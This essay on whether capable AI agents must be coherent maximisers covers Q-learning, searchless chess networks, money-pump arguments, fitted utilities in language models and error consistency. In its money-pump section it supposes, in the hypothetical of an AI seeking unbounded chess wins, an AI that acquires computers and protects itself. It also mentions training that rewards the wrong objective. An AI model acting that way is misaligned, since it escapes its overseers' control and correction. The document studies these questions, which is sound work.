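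An agent that always did what had worked best so far might never find this out. If its first move from cell 2 happened to be left, the estimate for left would rise to 1 while the estimate for right stayed at 0, and it would go left from cell 2 forever. This is why the theorem that Watkins and Dayan proved has a demanding condition about trying things. The estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if:

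- the world has finitely many states and actions, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action;
- the rewards are bounded and γ is less than 1;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each action in each state, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum;
- the agent stores a separate estimate for every action in every state.

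Learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the fourth condition. Their sum is infinite, which lets the agent recover from any initial estimate, and the sum of their squares is finite, which lets random fluctuations average out. A constant rate of 0.5 works in the row of cells only because nothing there is random. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) emphasise in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that how the agent chooses what to try makes no difference as long as the conditions hold. The agent could act at random throughout training and still learn the best policy.

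The 1992 proof also gives an exact sense in which the stored values are a plan. In an imaginary card game, each step the agent has taken has its own card, which lists the state, action, reward and next state. The cards are stacked with the most recent on top. To take an action in a given state, a player goes down the deck to the first card that matches both and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it lists, and continues with only the cards underneath. On tails, the player looks for the next matching card. The bottom card holds the agent's initial estimates.

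Watkins and Dayan proved that the agent's Q-values are exactly the values of perfect play in this card game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real world, so the best way to play it becomes the best way to act. The agent never plays the game, but its simple updates give the same numbers as perfect planning in a world made from its own past. If the agent keeps its records and reuses them repeatedly, the method becomes ordinary planning with a learned model. Watkins and Dayan describe the two methods as ends of a continuum.

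John Wentworth makes a related point in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to calculate them again. In his example, a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it into a number with a high score, applying one of four operations each turn. From 23, the operations give 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the stored value of having 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest of the stored values of those four numbers at turn 6. If every entry matches the next turn's entries in this way, and the final entries match the true scores, a player who always moves to the number with the highest stored value gets the best possible final score.

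The row of cells has similar checks. The value of cell 3 should be 0.9 times the value of cell 4, which is 9. If someone changes it to 1, an agent in cell 2 compares 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with 2 and goes left. Anyone can find the error by comparing only cells 3 and 4.

These checks depend on the environment, and the goal affects only the values at the end. So if the stored values fail the checks, we can tell that an agent following them doesn't maximise any score for final outcomes, even without knowing the intended score. Wentworth thinks people's stored values often go wrong through memes. For example, someone who hears that it is very important to spread the word about something may start to value spreading it, whether or not doing so serves anything else they want. His argument leaves out chance and approximation, but he expects a weaker form of it to hold when they are included.

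### Selecting reflexes that work together

Rules can also come to fit together without any individual learning them. In *Consequentialists*, the essay on Yudkowsky's use of the word, David Udell defines a consequentialist as "a coherent profile of reflexes" plus an inventory. Reflexes are coherent if together they keep bringing in resources. The inventory is a place where those resources stay more reliably than they would by chance.

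Udell imagines a world of simple creatures with random reflexes. When one of them finds a blue fruit, it might eat it, hide it, jump on it or run away from it. Most combinations of reflexes achieve nothing. For example, a creature with one reflex to put things into its mouth and another to spit out whatever is in its mouth will struggle to eat. If staying alive uses calories, the survivors will be creatures whose reflexes together bring in enough calories to live on. If creatures can also use calories to hunt for more, the best hunters will be those that value calories at the same rate across all their reflexes.

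His model for this is the early cell, which may have begun as a bubble in porous rock. The pumps in a cell's membrane let some ions in and keep others out. One pump working in the wrong direction can undo what the rest achieve, so evolution would have favoured membranes whose pumps all worked in the same direction, even though no pump has any information about the others.

The essay quotes a similar argument that Yudkowsky made in a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo. A person who correctly follows a long chain of arithmetic reaches a true statement about numbers, although nothing in their head checks each step against all numbers. He argues that limited creatures sometimes "obey local relations that in turn add up to a global coherence". He thinks the same happens when training or evolution removes small wasteful habits.

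His example of waste is someone who trades five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades an orange for an apple. If they trade the other orange at the same rate, they end up with two apples instead of five. (In another version, the two oranges fetch four apples, so they lose only one.) Each trade might look reasonable by itself, but the first two together make sense only if an orange is worth at least 2.5 apples, and the last only if an orange is worth at most one.

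Dropping any of the three trades breaks the chain. More generally, if every trade an agent accepts is fair or better according to one list of prices, no trade lowers the total value of its inventory, and neither does a sequence of a thousand trades. Rules that each cover only one trade can therefore move that value in one overall direction, even if the agent doesn't foresee the sequence.

An agent that never wastes anything may still be far from maximising. For example, an agent that refuses every trade never loses by trading, but it never gains either. Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that an agent must have consistent preferences if it is to avoid self-defeating choices. The post *there are no coherence theorems* disputes the stronger claim that a theorem shows that any agent that avoids such choices maximises expected utility.

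A trader that accepts a trade only if it gets more of one fruit and no less of any other can never trade its way into a loss, but no utility function over what it holds describes its choices. It won't swap one apple for 101 oranges, and it won't swap 100 oranges for one apple. A utility function that fitted both refusals would have to rate one apple at least as highly as 101 oranges, and 100 oranges at least as highly as one apple. It would therefore rate 100 oranges at least as highly as 101, which contradicts the trader's choice to always accept an extra orange.

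If both fruits are only calories to the trader, a rival that takes the 101 oranges will eat better, and selection will favour the rival. So selection can push creatures towards a common exchange rate as well as away from losses, but only for things that can be obtained with a common resource. Inconsistencies that cause no loss can survive. Wentworth describes a system that gives up a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If the swaps are free, the system keeps going round the cycle and loses only time.

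Udell expects coherence to spread from one resource to others. He contrasts ordinary bureaucrats, who follow the rulebook even when doing so defeats its purpose, with bold and capable ones who are used to getting around obstacles and would probably get around an incompetent boss too. A commenter was unconvinced, because an office that is bad at helping the public could still unite against hostile management, and one that is good at it might not. Udell replied that he had meant the comparison only as an illustration. It is still unclear how far reflexes that handle one resource well will handle another.

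### Tables too big to fill and rewards that move

A table with five cells is easy to write down, but tables soon become too large to fill in. If an agent's situation is described by 100 features, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10³⁰. Filling in the table at a billion entries per second would take nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Q-learning would need to visit every entry many times.

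A real stack of heuristics must therefore use one rule for many situations, including new ones. "Step right" already does this for three cells. But the guarantee for Q-learning depends on a separate entry for every situation and action. Watkins showed that the method may not converge correctly if the agent stores its values in another way. So there is no general proof that a stack small enough to build will behave like the planner.

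Fixed rules can also become outdated when rewards change. If the rewards in the row of cells are swapped, so that cell 1 gives 10 and cell 5 gives 2, the copied table still sends the agent right. From cell 2, the agent gets 2 on its third step when it could have had 10 on its first. A planner with an up-to-date model would go left from every cell. A Q-learner that is still exploring would recover more gradually. With α = 0.5, going left from cell 2 three times would raise its estimate for that move from 2 to 6, then 8, then 9, which is above the old estimate of 8.1 for going right.

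*orthogonality is expensive* makes the general point that a policy optimal for one reward function may do very poorly under another. Someone who foresees a change in rewards can add it to the table. With one row for each combination of cell and reward arrangement, six rules are enough to match the planner again. But each possible change the table has to cover multiplies its size, whereas a planner needs only the new rewards.

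### Chess without search

Chess has too many positions to list in a table, which makes it a good test of how well a compressed set of rules can stand in for planning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) set out to copy Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations. They took the positions from 10 million online games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

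A neural network with 270 million parameters was trained to predict the estimates. It scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining the opponent's possible replies. With 57 estimates for each parameter, the network couldn't store them individually. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in the test had appeared in training, yet the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. On the Lichess website, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs.

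Ruoss and colleagues called the first of these ratings grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think that goes too far, because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. The network was also weaker than the program it was trained to imitate, scoring 2299 to that program's 2711 in a tournament between programs.

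Some of the network's mistakes came from choosing each move afresh. The network sorts winning chances into 128 bands, and in an overwhelmingly good position several moves may fall into the top band. One may give checkmate in three moves and another in five. The network sometimes plays one move towards the first checkmate and then one towards the second, and each delay gives it another opportunity to blunder. In such positions, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the leading moves.

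The same thing happens in the row of cells if γ is 1. Cells 2, 3 and 4 then all have a value of 10, because the agent can reach cell 5 from any of them and delay doesn't reduce the reward's value. Stepping left from cell 4 is worth as much as stepping right, so an agent that picks at random between equally good moves may move back and forth, even though every stored value is correct and passes its local check. If γ is 0.9, stepping left from cell 4 and then coming back is worth only 8.1, so the agent goes straight to cell 5.

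The network also can't predict a draw by repetition, because its input includes the current position but not how often it has occurred. A table can match a planner only if its rows contain the information the planner uses.

Later work has improved searchless play and tested it in less familiar settings. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a network designed for playing strength. In one position, the network plays to trap a white rook when there is a white pawn on b2, but not when the pawn is missing. In another, it finds a famous king walk by the grandmaster Nigel Short. These are individual examples, but they involve the kind of long-term idea that people usually attribute to planning.

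Unfamiliar positions are harder. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size after removing positions that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. They then compared its moves with Stockfish's:

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
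|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over much better than its knowledge of good moves. It also adapted less well than search-based chess engines to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, although the gap was smaller in games against Lichess users.

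Mészáros and colleagues included Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because it assumes Black is trying to give checkmate, so the researchers used a version adapted to other variants. A planner can handle a new objective only if its own objective is changed to match.

Miłosz and colleagues combined imitation with learning from self-play. A network that imitates a search engine learns from positions that the engine reached, but when it plays alone it makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. So they had Leela's network play against itself without search and adjusted it according to the results. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on a large set of puzzles and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves. Its playing strength stayed the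 same or rose slightly.

The condition about trying every action also mattered here. Without a way to preserve variety, training made the network settle on a single line of play, so Miłosz and colleagues penalised it for giving up moves that the original network had rated as promising. Even then, it learned to solve only puzzles where the original network had come close to choosing the right move, and none where that move's original probability was below about 5%. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at solving them but lost roughly 260 rating points in play, so a stack of heuristics can get better at many separate situations while getting worse at winning.

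### From reflex to plan

The networks fall somewhere between lookup tables and the usual kind of planner, and Ngo's spectrum from heuristic to agent allows for such systems. As an example of movement along the spectrum, he describes how ordinary concern for other people can build up into a utilitarian part of someone's character that seriously pursues consequences.

The original account of shard theory describes how this might start in a baby with a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of it. One day the baby happens to turn around, sees some juice and drinks it, and the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. Soon it turns around whenever it remembers juice behind it. It is also learning to predict the effects of its movements, so it can acquire a rule such as "if a movement will bring juice into view, make it". If it goes back and forth between the juice and a friendly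 adult, it reaches neither, so it also learns to stick with one.

The last rule about juice looks like a heuristic, but applying it requires a prediction. If someone puts the juice somewhere new, a baby who has only learned to turn around will turn the wrong way, but a baby who predicts where the juice will come into view can turn towards it.

A reader of Ngo's post objected that shard theory doesn't explain how rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" become shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other. One of the theory's proponents agreed that there was a substantial gap.

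Chess networks let researchers examine part of that middle. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. In one puzzle, stopping at early layers produced greedy captures, stopping at a later one produced a check, and the full network produced the correct knight sacrifice. Earlier research had found that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one, although nobody programmed it to look ahead. These findings don't show whether every competent set of rules must contain something like this.

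The network didn't always act on such a calculation. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer play. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

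## When calling a system a maximiser says something about it

When Leela's network found a winning sacrifice but played a quiet move, it failed to maximise its chance of winning. We could also say that it maximised something else, such as a mixture of winning and safety. But if we can choose anything as the something else, we can describe any system as a maximiser, whatever it does.

### A utility function for a rock

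Suppose a rock lies in a field for a year, and a utility function assigns 1 to the history in which it lies exactly where it did and 0 to every other history. The rock has achieved the highest possible utility, so it is a maximiser.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this kind of construction to argue against the idea that advanced AI systems must pursue goals because they will maximise expected utility. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals.

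The construction also works for a whole policy. The utility function can give the system 1 point for each action that its policy prescribes and 0 for any other action, but this rule alone can reward straying from the policy. In the row of cells, the agent that starts in cell 2 steps right three times and its run ends, so it gets 3 points. If it stepped left once from cell 4 and then returned to its policy, it would get 4 points because the run would last longer. The utility function therefore has to withhold all points after the first departure from the policy. The agent would then get only 2 points for straying in this way, and it does best by following its policy.

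Even apparently foolish behaviour can be described as maximising. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. They end up with an apple again and three pence less. But they may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. In that case, every swap got them what they wanted.

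We could rule this out by letting utility depend only on what the person holds. Nobody who likes money would then pay three pence to end up with the same apple. But this would also rule out agents that care about how things happen, such as someone who wants to keep a promise.

A utility function is more useful when it is much shorter than a list of the behaviour it describes. With 500 outcomes, there are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs to choose between. A table of choices needs an entry for every pair, while a utility function needs only 500 numbers, and we can use it to predict choices we haven't seen. The rock's utility function is just a record of what the rock did, so we can't use it to predict anything new.

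### Simplicity, resources and detours

In *Consequentialists*, Udell, who describes agents as coherent sets of reflexes, deals with the rock by preferring simple utility functions. Simplicity depends on the language the functions are written in, and someone could invent a language in which the rock's function is very short. Udell compares choosing a language to choosing a prior, the probabilities a Bayesian reasoner starts with. Some priors are so strange that no amount of evidence would correct them, but in practice people can easily find reasonable ones.

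He also makes agency depend on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the motion of every particle would gain nothing by treating a dog as an agent, but the rest of us will predict the dog much better if we expect it to bark at the postman than if we treat it like a pair of glasses on a table.

Requiring a simple utility function doesn't by itself exclude the rock. "Get as low as possible" is simple and predicts a rock on a hillside quite well, although Udell thinks no simple utility function predicts a rock well.

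We can also ask whether a system uses resources placed near it. Udell points out that putting a hundred-dollar bill on a rock doesn't bring the rock closer to its goals, and that anyone can take the bill away. We can also ask whether the system finds another way when something blocks it, as Udell expects bold bureaucrats to get around an incompetent boss. A rock that rolls into a hollow stays there, even if the rim is only a centimetre high and a deep valley lies beyond it.

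| System | A simple goal that predicts it | Resources placed nearby | A blocked route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Getting lower, on a slope | Ignores them | Stops |
| Digger wasp | Stocking its burrow, if nobody interferes | Uses prey and nectar, but little else | Often repeats the same step |
| Cat | Food, warmth and safety | Eats until it is full | Tries another way |
| Firm | Revenue | Uses almost anything it can sell or put to work | Changes its supplier or product |

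The wasp is the hardest to classify. It drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow, leaves it there, and goes inside to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres meanwhile, the wasp drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre did this to one wasp about forty times, and it never pulled the cricket straight in. Wasps from another colony gave up the routine after two or three repetitions. "It wants a stocked burrow" predicts the wasp's behaviour very well until somebody interferes, after which "it inspects the burrow whenever a cricket reaches the edge" predicts it better.

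A wall between cells 3 and 4 would have a similar effect on the table copied from a planner. A planner that knows about the wall turns back and collects the 2 in cell 1. The table still says "step right" for cell 3, so an agent that follows it pushes against the wall forever. Someone could add rows for walls, and the agent would then turn back too. A stack can pass the detour test wherever its rules cover the detour, so the test is more informative when the designer did not anticipate the obstacle and the training did not cover it.

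A single trial of the resource test may not distinguish a satisfied agent from a rock. The cat walks past a full bowl if it has just eaten, but repeating the trial when it is hungry reveals the difference. Continuing to add resources also shows whether the system ever stops taking them. The cat stops after a bowl or so, but a firm whose routines are always aimed at more revenue does not. The resource test can therefore provide evidence about whether an agent is bounded, which a utility function fitted to a few of its choices may not.

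The cat would also ignore the hundred-dollar bill, although Udell describes such bills as useful to essentially any agent. We have to know which resources a system can use before we can test whether it uses them.

### A short formula that reveals no goals

In the replies to Udell, a commenter argued that a simplicity requirement would not be enough. They thought one could probably find a reasonably concise "energy function" for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. This is a formula whose lowest value is found by running the network. It might be about as complex as the network itself, but it would be about weights and activations, so we wouldn't learn much from it about what the characters the model plays want, or how agentic they are.

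Udell might have answered that a meaningful utility function should be much shorter than the whole policy. The commenter anticipated this answer and expected that shorter, approximate energy functions would also exist and be just as uninformative about long-term behaviour.

Udell replied that something similar might be true of human brains. He models people as gathering money, prestige and other social resources because those are the concepts he has, and he would use stranger concepts if he had some that predicted people better. This is a reasonable defence of how he models people, but it doesn't answer the objection. To find out what a system will pursue, we need a function that is short and about things the system could pursue. "Get as low as possible" is short and predicts how the rock on the hillside will move, but it doesn't reveal any aim.

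The same commenter doubted that gathering power goes with a consequentialist way of thinking, since top politicians don't seem to have especially coherent beliefs. Udell conceded that this counted against his account. The commenter also warned against identifying consequentialists by their effects alone, because covid would then count as one for infecting billions of people and mutating around vaccines.

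Variants of a virus that a vaccine stops leave fewer descendants, so the lineage finds a way around the vaccine even though no single virus does. The lineage arguably counts as a consequentialist agent on the broad definition, although it doesn't forecast anything. It also passes the resource and detour tests, so passing them is not evidence of planning.

### Money pumps and the coherence argument

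Some people have tried to show that any sufficiently capable agent must maximise expected utility. Bales sets out a simple version of the argument:

1. If an agent's preferences are incoherent, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. Capable agents will avoid this.
3. Therefore, capable agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

A series of trades like this is a *money pump*. The person who paid three pence for their own apple was caught in one, unless their tastes really changed with the time. The argument relies on a theorem to get from the first two steps to the third. Under this theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it maximises expected utility. A *prospect* here is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

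| Axiom | What it requires | Does violating it allow a money pump? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Between any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Disputed |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | Yes |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a good enough gamble between A and C, but not for a bad enough one | Nobody has found one |
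| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, with C as the alternative in both cases | Yes |

The gap at continuity is enough for Bales to reject the first step. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or any risk at all. This looks excessive, but each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Bales suggests that an AI system designed to promote wellbeing could behave this way if it assigned infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering. A swindler might promise it an infinite benefit for £100, but the system would still have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 had a better use.

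Completeness is more contentious. Suppose an agent prefers a painting to the same painting with a scratch on it, but has no preference between either of them and a violin. If it will make any swap that it doesn't consider a change for the worse, someone can get it to swap the painting for the violin, and then the violin for the scratched painting. It ends up with a painting it likes less than the one it started with.

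The agent can protect itself by never accepting anything it considers worse than something it has already given up. It then refuses the scratched painting and keeps the violin. Its preferences are still incomplete, and no utility function over what it holds fits them, as with the trader who wouldn't swap an apple for 101 oranges. A utility function over whole histories would fit, but that is true of any agent.

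Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no money pump succeeds against AI systems with incomplete preferences. Bales suspects that one does if we only want to model how such systems behave, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

### Whether capable agents avoid money pumps

Companies face strong competition, yet their boards often vote in a way that can produce circular preferences. In Bales's example, a board has to choose between X, Y and Z. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob for Z over X. The board's preferences are circular even though each director's are consistent. A firm can therefore pass all three of the earlier tests and pursue revenue without end while violating one of the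 axioms.

Bales mentions evidence that people violate the axioms in ways that many other animals do not. This may be because more intelligent creatures have more detailed preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

His main argument is that making every preference consistent takes more computation and effort than it is worth. A money pump does no harm unless somebody operates it, and that person must know the agent's preferences and have the right things to trade. Someone who wants to exploit the agent can also use fraud or force, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. That computation and effort could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market.

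An agent may even have reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to swap C for A, and the original agent would see that as paying for a worse outcome.

Bales concludes that competition and training may push AI systems part of the way towards maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and where people are likely to exploit them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the link between coherence and goals against Shah, and also describes it as a force. This claim is much weaker than the original conclusion but more plausible, because it allows for boards that vote in circles and still make money.

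Even the original conclusion would tell us little without limits on the utility function, because even a rock would then count as a maximiser. Bales therefore thinks the argument needs independent evidence about what AI systems are likely to want. He gives the example of a system that gets 1 unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. Such a system would have reason to acquire computers and protect itself, because both would help it win more games.

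The earlier chess program, by contrast, chooses only among legal moves in the current game. Its preferences among positions can be perfectly consistent, and nobody can exploit it by offering a series of losing trades, because it makes no trades outside the game. So an agent can be inexploitable within a limited scope, and this gives it no reason to widen that scope. The system that aims to win endless games is dangerous because its goal is unbounded, and the coherence argument doesn't show that capable agents will have unbounded goals.

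### Consistent preferences in language models

Language models provide a way to test whether a utility function can do better than a list of choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. A model may answer differently each time, so the researchers repeated the questions in both orders and counted the answers. They then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, using the formula

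P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This description uses 1,000 numbers to cover choices between 124,750 possible pairs, and it predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. If a model answered by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would be circular, because two of the eight possible patterns are. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular.

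Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. With ten paintings to choose from, a random choice would match that answer only 10% of the time. So the fitted utilities, unlike the rock's utility function, predict answers that weren't used to fit them.

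This is still evidence about what models answer, and a model that says it would save a particular painting might not act to save it. The method can also hide some inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swap the order, so the formula treats it as indifferent between the outcomes, although it was only responding to their position.

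Another of their results suggests that the models are less coherent when choosing between rewards at different times. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of money falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over longer ones. This pattern fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

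Suppose an agent divides each amount by 1 plus the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750 to it. But if both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it prefers the $1,500. It would then pay a penny to switch to the later payment, and another penny a year later to switch back. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test for such reversals, but a model that really followed its discount curve would be open to a money pump. An agent with a constant discount factor γ, like the planner in the row of cells, would not be.

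The study also bears somewhat on boundedness. When the researchers varied the quantity N of something, such as lives saved in a country, a utility of a × ln(N) + b often fitted well. If a is positive, this utility has no upper bound, and going from one to two adds as much as going from one million to two million. But the formula may not hold beyond the quantities in the questions, and preferring more in a questionnaire is very different from making an unlimited effort to get it.

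### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a "hot mess" should fail in different ways. They usually gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

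For example, suppose a program has to pass one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a model passes 90% of the time, its average squared error is 0.1. Its average score is 0.1 short of a pass, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Its error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. For a model that passes only 10% of the time, the error is 0.9, the variance is again 0.09, and the error-incoherence is 0.1. With a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a better model is rated more "incoherent".

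The LessWrong user RobertM makes a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model could have tiny errors of both kinds and still count as highly incoherent, because the measure only compares them. One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. A commenter added that the best way to play many games is to vary one's moves at random, which doesn't make a player incoherent.

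The clearest result is that errors were less consistent where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle why, since the main one groups questions by the length of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to sort questions by difficulty too. But they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts were still much less consistent. Accuracy was similar in both groups, so the link between error-incoherence and the pass rate can't easily explain the difference.

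The results for model size are more mixed. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models failed more consistently on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their failures became less consistent or stayed about the same, with a noisy trend. RobertM pointed out that in the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors apologised for the hastily written blog post that accompanied it, but defended the finding that more intelligent models don't consistently make more consistent errors.

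Hägele and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles copying a planner into a table. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, trained networks of various sizes to imitate its steps, and then let each network continue from its own previous steps. As the networks got larger, they got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep up a long series of steps. This suggests that when a stack of heuristics is trained to imitate a maximiser, small errors in the steps may be harder to remove than a wrong objective. RobertM objected that the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence about misaligned goals.

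Combining several attempts makes errors more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged multiple answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Mazeika and colleagues also combined repeated answers before fitting utilities. The two studies are compatible because a model could have stable preferences on average but act on them unreliably. Averaging helps less when an agent acts in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt before making the next.

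RobertM also remarked that a rock would be extremely coherent by the paper's definition. The author who defended the paper replied that error-incoherence is undefined for a rock until somebody specifies an objective and a way to compare the rock's results with it. The main experiments had such objectives, and Hägele and colleagues believe these matched what people intended. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models become more capable, because a model that gets better at pursuing the wrong objective will miss the right one more consistently.

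## Whether competent rules must contain a model of the world

A lineage of viruses can evolve to evade a vaccine without forecasting anything, so some competent behaviour needs no model. In a 1991 paper, the roboticist Rodney Brooks went much further, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops between sensing and acting. A robot that needs to know whether a door is open can look at the door instead of maintaining a description of the building that may be out of date.

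Brooks rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but he said a robot could still have partial models of the world. He was replying to critics who took him to mean that a robot should have no representation of the world. *Intelligence without Representation*, which is a history of the idea and has the same title as Brooks's own paper, quotes his reply.

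On the stronger reading, a stack of heuristics could become as capable as any planner without containing a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that there is a limit to how capable an agent can become without one.

### What the agent has to be able to do

Their theorem is about an environment with finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. (The row of cells doesn't qualify, because a run that has ended in cell 5 can't return to cell 3.)

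The agent can receive many goals. Each is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report that the machine is broken.

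For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 50% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Theorem 1 says that, if n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ for every such probability, with an error of at most

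|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075, for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101. For an agent that can handle goals of depth 10,001, it is at most about 0.0075. So to cut the bound to a tenth, the agent has to handle goals about a hundred times as deep.

Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. When δ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth 10,001 the error is at most about 0.022.

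The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 has an error of up to 0.0047, so the estimate could be zero or more than five times the true value. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard and still badly wrong about unusual events, which other agents may be able to exploit.

### Bets on a sticky door

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3, and the door then swings shut. We give the robot a goal that it can pursue by pressing either a red or a blue button and then pushing the door ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Once it has pressed a button, it can only keep pushing.

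| k | Chance of success with red | Chance of success with blue | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Blue |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Blue |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Red |
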